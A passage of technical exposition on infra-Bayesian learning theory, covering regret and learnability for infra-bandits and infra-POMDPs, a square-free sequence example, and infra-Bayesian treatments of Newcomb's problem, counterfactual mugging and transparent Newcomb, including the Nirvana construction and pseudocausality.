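Discounted utility is a weighted average of these running averages, and the weight on any fixed early period tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The regret therefore tends to zero. Since the policy doesn't use a list of hypotheses, the same policy learns every infra-bandit with the given actions and observations.

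Murphy knows the policy and plans for the agent's whole life, so he might try to mislead it about which action is better. Suppose $a$ always gives a reward of 0.5 and the law leaves the reward of $b$ open. Murphy lets $b$ give 1 for the first thousand steps, so that the agent comes to prefer it, and 0 after that. The agent stays with $b$ until its average reward falls to 0.5, which takes another thousand steps. By then the agent has earned 1,000, the same as $a$ would have given. With discounting it has earned more than $a$ would have given, because the high rewards came first. To make a bad action look good, Murphy must first give the agent extra reward, and the agent switches once later losses have cancelled that surplus.

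This depends on the agent continuing to track its rewards. An agent that experimented for a thousand steps and then settled permanently on one option would pick $b$ and earn nothing from then on.

### Laws with states

Murphy's options in an infra-bandit depend only on the latest action. To model environments with memory, *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* (Gelb, 2025) generalises the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an infra-MDP, the infra-Bayesian version, each state and action determine a credal set of distributions over the next state.

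Gelb's example is a population of Sumatran tigers that is either extant or extinct. Each year a conservation group either manages the population or does nothing. With management, the probability of extinction is 0.06. Without it, the probability depends on how well the subpopulations are connected, which is hard to measure. The probability is 0.2 at 25% connectivity and 0.08 at 50%. A complete model would need a separate state for each level of connectivity. Merging these into the single state "extant" leaves a credal set in which the probability of extinction without management ranges from 0.08 to 0.2.

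States can be merged this way in general. When several states of a large model become one, the merged state's credal set is the closed convex hull of everything the original states could lead to. The large model then satisfies the smaller law, so any value that a policy guarantees under that law also holds in the large model. An agent can thus have a true hypothesis about a world far too big for it to model, although the value it can guarantee is lower.

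When Murphy can choose afresh after every step, planning is simple too. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the agent can work backwards from the end with

$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[u(s,a)+\min_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\theta}\,V_{n+1}(s')\Big],$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the credal set for the next state. In the coin example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, working backwards gave the wrong plan, because Murphy had to settle on one environment before the coin fell. Here the law itself lets him choose again each time. For an infinite life with discounting and finitely many states and actions, Appel and Kosoy proved that some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

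In an infra-POMDP (PO stands for "partially observable"), the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. The main theorem about infra-POMDPs, which Matolcsi credits to Kosoy and states without proof, is that any class of finite-state, communicating, crisp infra-POMDPs is learnable.

- **Crisp** means that the law uses ordinary credal sets, so Murphy's choice at each step is a probability distribution.
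- **Finite-state** means that each law has finitely many hidden states, though the class as a whole may have no upper limit on their number. With infinitely many states, every mistake might be reversible and yet take longer and longer to reverse, and the agent could lose a fixed share of its utility on the way back.
- **Communicating** means that for any two states, the agent has a policy that leads from one to the other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the law. This excludes traps. The tiger law fails the condition, because nothing leads back from extinction.

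The latest observation has to be treated as an output of the hidden state, not as part of it. If it were part of the state, Murphy could make some states unreachable by withholding an observation forever, and even simple infra-bandits would fail the third condition.

Gelb shows how to write any law of the kind defined above as an infra-POMDP whose hidden state consists of an environment and the history so far, so partial observability alone doesn't limit what a law can express. That construction usually needs infinitely many states, so the theorem covers only a small part of all laws. But some limit on the opponent is unavoidable. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), which studies how fast regret can fall, points out that reinforcement learning is statistically intractable against an environment free to change its behaviour between episodes.

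### What carries over from the classical theory

Two classical facts survive with the same proofs, since these use only that regret lies between 0 and 1.

A countable class of laws is learnable if each of its finite subclasses is. To prove this, we list the laws and, for each $n$, choose a family of policies that learns the first $n$. Given $\gamma$, the agent uses the $n$-th family for the largest $n$, up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, for which the regret on each of the first $n$ laws is at most $1/n$. Every $n$ meets this condition once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, so as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the chosen $n$ grows without limit and the regret on each law tends to zero.

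If a countable class of laws $\Lambda_i$ is learnable and the prior $\zeta$ gives every law positive weight, then policies that maximise $\sum_i\zeta_i V_{\Lambda_i}(\pi)$ learn the class. Finding the optimal policy is usually infeasible, so theorems that assume only low regret are more useful than theorems about optimal policies.

A third classical result, the complete class theorem, changes more. It concerns finitely many states, an observation that may carry information about the state, and a payoff for each state and action. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some state. The theorem states that, if the agent may randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected payoff for some probability distribution over the states. Appel and Kosoy's 2020 version drops the randomisation. For any policy $\pi$ that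 is Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies, some infradistribution ranks $\pi$ strictly above every policy with different payoffs.

The proof writes the infradistribution down. If $f_\pi(s)$ is the expected payoff of $\pi$ in state $s$, and $M$ is the largest of these payoffs, then

$$h(f)=M+\min_s\big(f(s)-f_\pi(s)\big).$$

The function $h$ is monotone and concave, with $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$, so the duality theorem applies. The policy $\pi$ has value $M$. Any policy with different payoffs does worse than $\pi$ in at least one state, so its value is below $M$.

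For example, suppose three policies earn $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.3)$ in two states. No prior makes the last one best, because it beats $(1,0)$ only if the probability of the first state is below 0.43, and it beats $(0,1)$ only if that probability is above 0.53. The formula gives $h(f)=\min(f(0),\,f(1)+0.3)$, under which the three policies are worth 0.3, 0 and 0.6.

The theorem shows only that infradistributions can rationalise any choice that is not plainly dominated. Its proof builds the belief around the policy it is meant to justify, so the theorem gives no reason to hold one such belief over another. In 2020 Appel and Kosoy also conjectured a stronger version for rankings of policies that place a policy above $\pi$ whenever it does at least as well, in every state, as some mixture of policies ranked above $\pi$. For each such ranking, they conjectured, there is an infradistribution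 that reproduces it.

### The square-free sequence

The contrived policy learns every bandit but fails on an alternating sequence, where it keeps playing $b$, worth 0, instead of $a$, worth 1. Adding one hypothesis, the law that leaves every bit open, excludes that failure. Under this law, always playing $a$ guarantees 1, while the contrived policy guarantees only 0 because Murphy can produce the alternating sequence. Murphy can also produce any other sequence on which a policy might fail, so an agent that learns this law will play $a$ nearly all the time whatever it sees.

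The problem returns when the agent's utility also depends on the observations. Suppose that each 0 it observes earns 3 points and each play of $a$ earns 1 point (dividing by 4 keeps the utility between 0 and 1). If Murphy can show any bits, he does best by showing only 1s, which leaves an agent that plays $a$ with 1 point per step. If he shows alternating bits to exploit the contrived policy, the agent loses the point for $a$ but gets 1.5 points per step from the 0s. Murphy therefore does worse by misleading the agent, so the failure adds almost nothing to the agent's regret on this law.

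Matolcsi tests the theory on the square-free sequence, whose 0s are at the multiples of squares above 1. No finite-state law describes the sequence completely, but it satisfies the law that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and Murphy chooses the rest. A counter with 36 states can express this law, which fixes $\tfrac14+\tfrac19-\tfrac1{36}=\tfrac13$ of the bits. Murphy could therefore make up to $\tfrac23$ of the bits 1, slightly more than the sequence's actual density of 1s, which is $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61.

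Under this law the best policy always plays $a$. Murphy answers with a 1 at every free position, so the guarantee is $3\times\tfrac13+1=2$ points per step. Now let an agent with low regret on the law meet the square-free sequence, and let $q$ be the share of steps, weighted by the discount, on which it plays $a$. For a patient agent,

$$3\left(1-\frac{6}{\pi^2}\right)+q\ \ge\ 2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\ \ge\ \frac{18}{\pi^2}-1\approx0.82,$$

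up to an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The agent cannot play $b$ throughout, as a classical learner with a class of finite-state hypotheses could. If it did, it would earn only 1.18 points per step, and Murphy would have a reason to produce the sequence.

The agent may still play $b$ on up to 18% of the steps forever, even though $b$ never helps it. The sequence is slightly more favorable than the worst case the law allows, so the agent can lose the extra reward and still meet its guarantee. More detailed laws reduce this loss but need many more states.

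| The law sets to 0 all multiples of | States in the counter | Share of bits left free | Most that $b$ can be played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.750 | 43% |
| 4, 9 | 36 | 0.667 | 18% |
| 4, 9, 25 | 900 | 0.640 | 9.6% |
| 4, 9, 25, 49 | 44,100 | 0.627 | 5.7% |

The limit also depends on how many points a 0 is worth. If it were worth more than about 17 points instead of 3, the surplus under the 36-state law would offset the entire loss from playing $b$, and the law would give no protection on this sequence.

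The gap is easier to see if the agent's task is to guess each bit, with 1 point for a correct guess. The 36-state law lets the agent guarantee only a third of its guesses, since Murphy can make a known, deterministic policy wrong on all the other bits. An agent with low regret must therefore get at least a third of its guesses right on the square-free sequence, but these need not include every fourth and every ninth bit. It could guess 1 every time, which is wrong on all of those bits but right on 61% of the sequence. Matolcsi would have liked a proof that the agent learns the bits that follow the simple rule.

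Kosoy does not think that this would be the better goal, because particular guesses are only a means to doing well overall. The agent cannot rule out in advance that a wrong guess on a fourth bit would make other bits easier to predict. This is a good reply to the complaint about which guesses are right, but it doesn't address how many are right. An agent that guessed 0 on every fourth and ninth bit and 1 elsewhere would be right 94% of the time, using only the rule it has supposedly learned, whereas the theorem guarantees 33%.

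### How far the guarantees reach

Requiring the agent to be optimal for a prior, rather than just to have low regret, removes many silly policies, but another of Matolcsi's examples shows that it does not remove all of them. The agent earns points as before, and its actions have no effect on the bits. The bits spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a long run of 0s if the agent plays $b$ until a certain step. Each time the agent complies, the run does not come, and the bits spell out an apology and a bigger promise.

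To estimate the loss, suppose messages begin at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. The message at step $t$ asks the agent to choose $b$ until step $2t$ and promises only 0s from then until step $6t$. Otherwise about half the bits are 0s, so the run of 0s would be worth an extra 1.5 points per step. The agent's $n$-th hypothesis is that the first $n-1$ promises are false and the $n$-th is true, and its prior weight is $2^{-n}$. However many promises have failed, the agent therefore assigns probability one half to the next one being true. Complying loses the agent $t$ points, and the expected gain is $\tfrac12\times1.5\times4t=3t$ points, before discounting. With discounting, the agent complies with every message that begins before about step $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. The steps before that point carry 39% of the total discount weight, so the loss does not shrink as the agent becomes more patient.

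None of these hypotheses contains a trap, since ignoring any one promise loses the agent a fixed number of points. The class is learnable, and the agent learns it. But the class does not include the true environment, in which every promise is false.

Laws can fail in the same way. Suppose each hypothesis requires Murphy to send the messages and keep the $n$-th promise, and the prior also includes the law that places no restrictions on him. That law doesn't protect the agent, because under it Murphy would show only 1s and would not use 0s to send messages. A law that required about half the bits in every long block to be 0 would protect the agent if its prior weight were large enough. Matolcsi thinks a prior favouring simple hypotheses might avoid the problem, but might also do so for classical agents.

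The waste in the square-free example can also arise in everyday situations. Suppose an agent has learned only that a hot stove burns its hand, and expects the worst from everything else. If the rain then stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, it may do better than its law guarantees even if it burns its hand. In that case, it can keep its regret low without avoiding the stove. Matolcsi finds it odd that a change in the weather can remove a guarantee about something the agent has learned.

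One proposed remedy is a family of laws of the form "the stove burns, and everything else yields at least $x$ on average", with many values of $x$. An agent that had learned the right $x$ would have no unexplained surplus to waste. However, "on average" is hard to define. A law can require a certain average over every block of, say, a hundred steps, but alternating good and bad periods that keep getting longer break every such law. A law about the limit of the average excludes no finite history, so its closed set of distributions contains every distribution.

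The remaining option is the discounted average over the agent's whole life. The hypothesis would then depend on $\gamma$, but learnability only makes sense if the hypotheses stay fixed while $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose that under some law, the stove burns for the first half of the agent's life and afterwards turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove. It would lose a great deal by testing if the law is false, or by refusing to test if the law is true. If the number of burns were fixed instead, a patient agent could run the test with little loss.

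Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees are "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. A classical learner must have the whole environment among its hypotheses, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner needs only a law that comes close to explaining everything good that happens to it. Nobody has shown how detailed such laws must be in realistic worlds, or whether a learner could hold enough of them. The growing counters in the square-free example support his doubt. Kosoy is more hopeful about finding a prior that is both rich and tractable. She argues that a resource-limited form of Solomonoff's prior is intractable only for reasons like P ≠ NP, and that the broad abilities of deep learning suggest some usable prior exists.

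Kosoy's reply to Matolcsi also defended the agent at the stove, saying that it might be exploring, as early chemists did when they played with dangerous substances. She agreed that an agent can touch the stove and still have low regret, but thought that an agent using a natural learning algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

She then considered a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. She found that this fails as stated, because an environment can satisfy two laws that have no optimal policy in common. Weakening the requirement did not resolve the problem. Suppose observation $p$ is worth 1, observation $q$ is worth 0, and playing action $b$ subtracts 0.1. If Murphy is completely free, the noise test selects the policy of never playing $b$. But under a more specific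 law, $b$ might cause $p$, and playing $b$ after each $p$ can then pass the test.

A law under which the agent's actions cannot affect the observations would rule out such waste. Kosoy guessed that this would require random choices that Murphy cannot see. But allowing them would make it hard or impossible to represent problems in which something predicts the agent, and the theory is meant to solve those too. She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove, because with a rich enough prior it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

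## Newcomb's problem and environments that respond to the policy

In some problems, something predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor called Omega, which is never wrong, presents two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and Omega has put $1,000,000 in it if and only if it predicted that the agent would take box B alone. The agent may take only box B ("one-box") or both boxes ("two-box"). Agents who one-box get $1,000,000, and agents who two-box get $1,000.

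Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. It recommends two-boxing because the contents of box B are already fixed and box A adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how much the agent can expect to earn given that it takes the action, and recommends one-boxing. Infra-Bayesianism solves most of the standard paradoxes of this sort, but there is an important exception to Kosoy's claim to AXRP that it "basically solves all the paradoxes".

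An ordinary environment cannot represent Newcomb's problem as told, because each observation's probability depends only on the history so far and the latest action. The agent has not yet acted when Omega decides whether to fill box B, so the probability $p$ that the box is full must be the same for both choices. One-boxing then earns $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ on average and two-boxing earns $1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$, so two-boxing earns more whatever $p$ is.

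A modeller can avoid this by leaving out the step where the predictor fills the box and treating the money as a response to the agent's choice. This works for Newcomb's problem because the agent sees nothing that depends on the prediction until it has chosen. It fails if the agent sees the effects of the prediction before choosing, or if its payoff depends on what it would have done in a different situation.

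### The Nirvana construction

The agent's policy can still affect what happens to it, because Murphy knows the policy when he picks an environment. Appel and Kosoy's introduction uses this to build policy-dependent problems out of ordinary environments:

1. Describe the problem as a function that takes a policy as well as a history and an action, and returns a distribution over the next observation.
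2. For each policy the agent could have, make an ordinary environment in which that policy is Omega's fixed prediction.
3. Add a rule to each environment that sends the agent to Nirvana, a state of maximal or infinite reward, as soon as it acts differently from the prediction.
4. Take the set of all these environments as the hypothesis, and let Murphy choose among them.

Newcomb's problem has two environments. In one, Omega has predicted one-boxing and box B is full. In the other, Omega has predicted two-boxing and box B is empty.

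| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box, without the Nirvana rule | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| two-box, without the Nirvana rule | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| one-box, with the Nirvana rule | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| two-box, with the Nirvana rule | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without the rule, Murphy always chooses the empty box, and the agent does better by two-boxing. With the rule, an empty box would send a one-boxing agent to Nirvana, the worst outcome for Murphy. He therefore predicts correctly, and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes. The agent never reaches Nirvana, which serves only to keep Murphy from choosing a false prediction.

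If Nirvana has infinite reward, policies have to be deterministic. An agent that one-boxed with probability 0.99 would have some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite whichever environment Murphy chose. This is one reason the theory treats a randomised decision as a deterministic request to a random number generator in the environment.

### Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail

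In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying earns $\tfrac12(-100)+\tfrac12(10{,}000)=4{,}950$ dollars on average, and a policy of refusing earns nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, so an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses.

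In XOR blackmail, an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or if there are termites and the agent will not pay, and otherwise sends nothing. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, so it loses $0.99\times1{,}000+0.01\times1{,}000{,}000=10{,}990$ dollars on average. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when it has termites, and loses $10,000 on average. An agent following evidential decision theory pays, because among agents who receive the letter, those who pay have no termites. An agent following causal decision theory refuses, which is correct here.

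The Nirvana construction gives the better policy in both problems. Suppose the agent would pay the mugger, but Murphy picks the prediction that it would refuse. The coin still has an even chance of landing heads. If it does, the agent pays, contradicts the prediction and reaches Nirvana. In Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an evidential agent who is certain that Omega is right. The two agents choose differently in the other problems because the infra-Bayesian agent evaluates its whole policy and keeps to it after an observation.

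### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal laws

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of Appel and Kosoy's 2020 posts, sorts laws by how the results of different policies must fit together. Here a law $\Lambda$ can be any suitable map from policies to sets of distributions over histories, even one that does not come from a set of environments.

| Law | Condition on $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|
| causal | For every $P$ in $\Lambda(\pi)$, some environment produces $P$ with $\pi$ and produces a member of $\Lambda(\pi')$ with every other policy $\pi'$. |
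| pseudocausal | If $P$ is in $\Lambda(\pi)$, and $\pi'$ could produce every history to which $P$ gives positive probability, then $P$ is also in $\Lambda(\pi')$. |
| acausal | No condition of this kind. |

(When there are infinitely many histories, "has positive probability" means "is in the support of $P$".) Laws built from ordinary environments, like those for bandits and tigers, are causal. Every causal law without Nirvana is also pseudocausal, because if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ only in situations that never arise under $P$, an environment that produces $P$ with $\pi$ also produces it with $\pi'$.

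Counterfactual mugging is not causal because the agent makes no relevant choice after tails, so a causal environment would have to pay out or not regardless of the policy. XOR blackmail is not causal either, because the chance of getting the letter is 99% under one policy and 1% under the other before the agent acts. But both are pseudocausal. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying leads to the history "heads, pay" half the time, and a policy of refusing can never produce that history, so pseudocausality places no constraint here.

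For all three kinds, the sets must also be nonempty, closed and convex, and a change of policy in the distant future must have little effect on what happens now. In repeated Newcomb, Omega may fill the box if it predicts that the agent will one-box for the next hundred rounds, but it cannot make this depend on the agent one-boxing forever, since a change in the policy a million rounds from now would then alter the first round. For laws with Nirvana, Murphy must always have at least one option that avoids it, or the agent would ignore everything else and pursue infinite reward.

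Two translation theorems connect these laws with sets of environments when Nirvana is worth an infinite reward:

- **Pseudocausal laws.** Adding Nirvana wherever the agent departs from a prediction turns any pseudocausal law into a causal one, which can then be written as a set of environments. Discarding every option that involves Nirvana gives back the original law. Discarding those options from any causal law leaves a pseudocausal law.
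- **Acausal laws.** The same translation works for acausal laws if environments may also give an observation an infinitesimal probability. Such a probability adds nothing to an ordinary average, but an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana still counts as infinite reward, so Murphy avoids it.

A further theorem links the theory to updateless decision theory, which chooses a complete policy in advance and sticks to it. Take any finite set $S$ of policy-dependent environments in which distant changes of policy have little effect now. Appel and Kosoy prove that some acausal law ranks as best exactly those policies that maximise

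$$\min_{e\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{e,\pi}[U].$$

If $S$ has one member, this is just what updateless decision theory recommends. The theorem assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis, so Appel and Kosoy call their analysis of the individual problems "cheating, in a sense". They are more interested in whether an agent can learn a problem by facing it repeatedly.

Infinite rewards fit badly with a learning theory in which utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the introduction also proposed a Nirvana that gives reward 1 at every step from then on. This is mathematically simpler but does not always force Murphy to predict truthfully. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Nirvana is worth only as much as the top prize, $10,000. If Murphy falsely predicts that a paying agent will refuse, the agent gets $\tfrac12(10{,}000)+\tfrac12(0)=5{,}000$ dollars on average. A true prediction gives it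 $4,950, so Murphy predicts truthfully. But if the agent is asked to pay only a tenth of the time, a true prediction gives it $8,990 on average and a false one gives it $1,000. Murphy then predicts falsely, and the agent's guarantee falls to $1,000.

In 2021 Appel proved a translation theorem for the finite case, in *Proofs Theorems 6 8 Propositions 2 3*. It states that adding Nirvana turns a pseudocausal law into a causal one and leaves the value of every policy unchanged, for every utility function between 0 and 1, if a history that contains Nirvana has a total utility of 1. The theorem requires a stronger form of pseudocausality, under which Murphy never gains by predicting the wrong policy. The mugging with the biased coin does not meet this condition.

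### Why the noiseless transparent case fails

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see inside box B before choosing. Omega fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. A policy now specifies one choice for an empty box and one for a full box, so there are four policies and four possible predictions. In the table, "2/1" means two-boxing if the box is empty and one-boxing if it is full.

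| Policy | Predicted 1/1 | Predicted 1/2 | Predicted 2/1 | Predicted 2/2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $0 |
| 1/2 | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana | Nirvana | $0 |
| 2/1 | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2/2 | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If Omega predicts truthfully, 1/1 and 2/1 earn $1,000,000 each. The maximin rule instead gives a tie between 2/1 and 2/2, although 2/2 earns only $1,000. The tie comes from the row for 2/1, where Murphy predicts 2/2 and leaves the box empty. The agent then takes both boxes, as predicted. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would do with a full box, and the agent cannot prove Murphy wrong because it never sees one.

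This is exactly what the pseudocausal condition excludes. The true law gives

$$\Lambda(2/2)=\{\text{empty, two-box, }\$1{,}000\},\qquad \Lambda(2/1)=\{\text{full, one-box, }\$1{,}000{,}000\},$$

with each history certain. An agent with policy 2/1 could also produce the history "empty, two-box, $1,000", because it acts just as 2/2 does when the box is empty. A pseudocausal law would therefore have to include that history in $\Lambda(2/1)$ as well, but the true law does not. Adding it lowers what 2/1 guarantees to $1,000. In the same way, a pseudocausal law would have to add "empty, one-box, $0", the result of policy 1/2, to $\Lambda(1/1)$, so no policy would guarantee more than $1,000.

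Perfect prediction alone does not cause this failure. In another version of the problem, Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent will two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is 1/2 (one-box if B is empty, two-box if it is full), which earns $1,001,000, and the infra-Bayesian agent finds it. If Omega falsely predicted two-boxing and left the box empty, the agent would refute the prediction by one-boxing. Appel and Kosoy explain that a perfect predictor causes no trouble when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, as when it turns down $1,000 after finding box B empty. The construction fails when the agent must make a good situation worse so that it can arise, as when it leaves $1,000 behind after finding box B full. A false prediction can then prevent the situation in which the agent would refute it.

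A little noise removes the problem if Nirvana is infinitely good. If Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake, even with probability one in a million, an agent with policy 2/1 may find it full and one-box, contrary to the prediction. The false prediction then has infinite value, so Murphy avoids it. Without noise, the value of the false prediction drops abruptly to $1,000. A closed set of ordinary environments that includes every small amount of noise must also include the noiseless limit, which is why the acausal translation needs infinitesimal probabilities.

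### Does Nirvana only return the answer that was put in?

One critic argued to Kosoy that the construction adds nothing beyond what the modeller puts in. The modeller decides by hand which combinations of policy and prediction are impossible, gives them infinite utility, and then applies a rule that ignores anything with infinite utility. The critic thought it would be simpler to exclude those combinations directly, and saw the failure on transparent Newcomb as evidence of this general problem, not an odd special case.

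Kosoy answered that the theory does not need Nirvana. With beliefs more general than credal sets, the transition probabilities can vanish when the agent departs from the prediction, so no special state is needed. Appel similarly reported, in a later note to the 2020 introduction, that what began as a "weird hack" now "pops straight out" of the mathematics.

The raw update $(m,b)\mapsto(Lm,\ b+m((1-L)g))$ shows how. Suppose a belief about Newcomb's problem allows two histories, "one-box, $1,000,000" and "two-box, $1,000", and assigns them no probabilities. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent updates on the fact that its policy is to one-box and counts every excluded history as worth 1, so that $g=1$. If $\delta$ stands for certainty of the one-boxing history and $\delta'$ for certainty of the two-boxing history, the update gives

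$$(\delta,0)\mapsto(\delta,0),\qquad (\delta',0)\mapsto(0,1).$$

The second a-measure is now worth 1 whatever happens, so it never lowers the minimum. This has the same effect as Nirvana, but it follows from the general update rule.

This is a good answer to the complaint that someone added infinite rewards by hand, but a weaker answer to the wider complaint, because the agent still has to count excluded histories as worth 1 and someone still has to list the histories consistent with a perfect predictor. Solving Newcomb's problem from that description is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

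Kosoy thinks the critic missed a more central point about learning. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in the form the theory needs. She thinks infra-Bayesianism should instead be compared with classical reinforcement learning in repeated games. A classical learner does well in the repeated form of the original Newcomb problem because it learns that one-boxing yields more reward. But it can fail to reach the best reward in other repeated games of this kind, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal.

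In repeated counterfactual mugging, for example, a learner might treat the rounds as independent and track how much each action earns in each situation. After heads, paying always loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it learns to refuse. Omega predicts this and stops paying out after tails, so the learner averages almost nothing per round instead of $4,950. A classical learner with a richer class of hypotheses might notice that payouts after tails go with having paid in earlier rounds, so whether a classical learner fails depends on its hypothesis class. Such a hypothesis also needs some luck to work, because the payouts actually depend on Omega's prediction.

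### Gelb's version with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism

Gelb carries out Kosoy's proposal in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (December 2025), which belongs to the series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. The basic object is a contribution, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1. The missing probability stands for the chance of a logical contradiction. Gelb works with losses, and a contradiction brings no loss, so in terms of utility the missing part is worth 1. A set $\Theta$ of contributions on a space $X$ therefore gives $U$ the value

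$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[U]+1-\theta(X)\Big).$$

Each contribution is an a-measure whose scale factor and constant add up to 1, so these beliefs are the cohomogeneous infradistributions. Gelb calls them "fuzzy" because a distribution can belong to them to a greater or lesser degree.

The problem becomes an infra-POMDP whose hidden state consists of a predicted policy and the observations so far in the current round. At the start of each round, Murphy can pick any prediction. While the agent acts as predicted, observations follow the rules of the problem. If the agent departs from the prediction, the only available contribution is zero everywhere, so all the probability vanishes.

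Gelb states pseudocausality as a condition on optimal policies. There must be an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that if $\pi^*$ could produce every possible history of another policy, that policy is also optimal. Transparent Newcomb fails this condition because neither of its optimal policies, 2/1 and 1/1, qualifies. The suboptimal policy 2/2 produces only a history that 2/1 could produce, and the suboptimal policy 1/2 produces only a history that 1/1 could produce.

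The main theorem covers any pseudocausal problem with finitely many steps per round. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best value the agent can guarantee in the infra-POMDP approaches the best value attainable in the real problem. Any family of policies whose regret in the infra-POMDP tends to zero becomes optimal for the real problem.

One half of the proof is short. Murphy can always predict truthfully, so no policy guarantees more than it would really earn. For the other half, let the agent play $\pi^*$ in every round, and let $U^*$ be its value per round. Pseudocausality implies that whenever Murphy's choice would hold the agent below $U^*$ in a round, there is some chance of a contradiction. Only finitely many choices matter within a round, so the chance of avoiding a contradiction is at most some fixed $\alpha<1$. If Murphy does this in $m$ rounds, the value of the agent's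 whole life is at least

$$\max\big(1-\alpha^m,\ \gamma^m U^*\big).$$

If $m$ is large, almost all the probability has vanished and the value is close to 1. If $m$ is small, a patient agent loses little in those few rounds. Murphy therefore cannot keep a very patient agent's value noticeably below $U^*$.

Noisy transparent Newcomb shows why repetition matters when Nirvana has only a finite value. Suppose Omega fills the box 1% of the time when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it full. A contradiction makes the whole run worth the highest prize, $1,001,000 per round. In a single round, policy 2/1 guarantees only

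$$0.99\times1{,}000+0.01\times1{,}001{,}000=11{,}000$$

dollars, because Murphy can afford to predict 2/2 falsely. This is exactly what 2/2 guarantees. Over many rounds the two policies separate.

| Rounds | Guaranteed average per round, policy 2/1 | Guaranteed average per round, policy 2/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 100 | $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | $964,000 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | $997,000 | $11,000 |

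With 1,000 rounds, Murphy does best by predicting falsely in about 99 of them. After that, the agent is too likely to have caught him already for another false prediction to be worth it. Without noise he would never be caught, so $\alpha$ would be 1 and the proof would not work.

Unlike the 2020 treatment, Gelb's version has no special state or infinite reward, and it connects these problems with regret. To have low regret, an agent with the right infra-POMDP among its hypotheses must eventually one-box, pay the mugger and refuse the blackmailer. Gelb describes the result as an approximation to functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory that gets all the examples right. Gelb also says that infra-Bayesian decision theory is defined well enough to run as code.

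The theorem does not show that an agent can achieve low regret on a whole class of such hypotheses. The learnability theorem for infra-POMDPs does not show this either, because it covers only crisp ones. Kosoy has said that an algorithm that tries different policies and keeps the successful ones would be enough if the speed of learning did not matter. She considers that beside the point, because such trial and error makes no use of regularities in the world. When she replied to the critic, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for infra-POMDPs of this general kind, though she thought it very likely that one exists.

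### Is pseudocausality a fair condition?

Every decision theory does badly on some problem designed to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of problems that favour an agent that picks options in alphabetical order, and nobody thinks this makes other agents irrational. A theory therefore needs a criterion for which problems are fair tests, and Kosoy leans towards making pseudocausality part of that criterion.

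She argues that learning conflicts with success in noiseless transparent Newcomb. To succeed, the agent has to keep to the best policy even after an observation that its own hypothesis rules out. But an agent that learns must drop a hypothesis after such an observation and act on the hypotheses that remain. She therefore accepts that an agent may depart from its original plan in these cases, and describes sticking to the plan there as being "too updateless".

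The critic replied that learning agents should learn to solve these problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy answered that an impossibility theorem probably existed, but she did not have one.

The simplest repeated version gives the critic some support. If an agent committed to one of the four policies at the start of each round and tried each in turn, it would soon see which earn the most. Whenever its policy is to one-box on a full box, Omega fills the box and the agent earns $1,000,000. Kosoy dismisses this blind trial and error, and it would be hopeless with many policies, but it succeeds on a problem that is not pseudocausal. An impossibility theorem would therefore have to concern agents that learn by testing hypotheses about the world, or situations that do not repeat so neatly.

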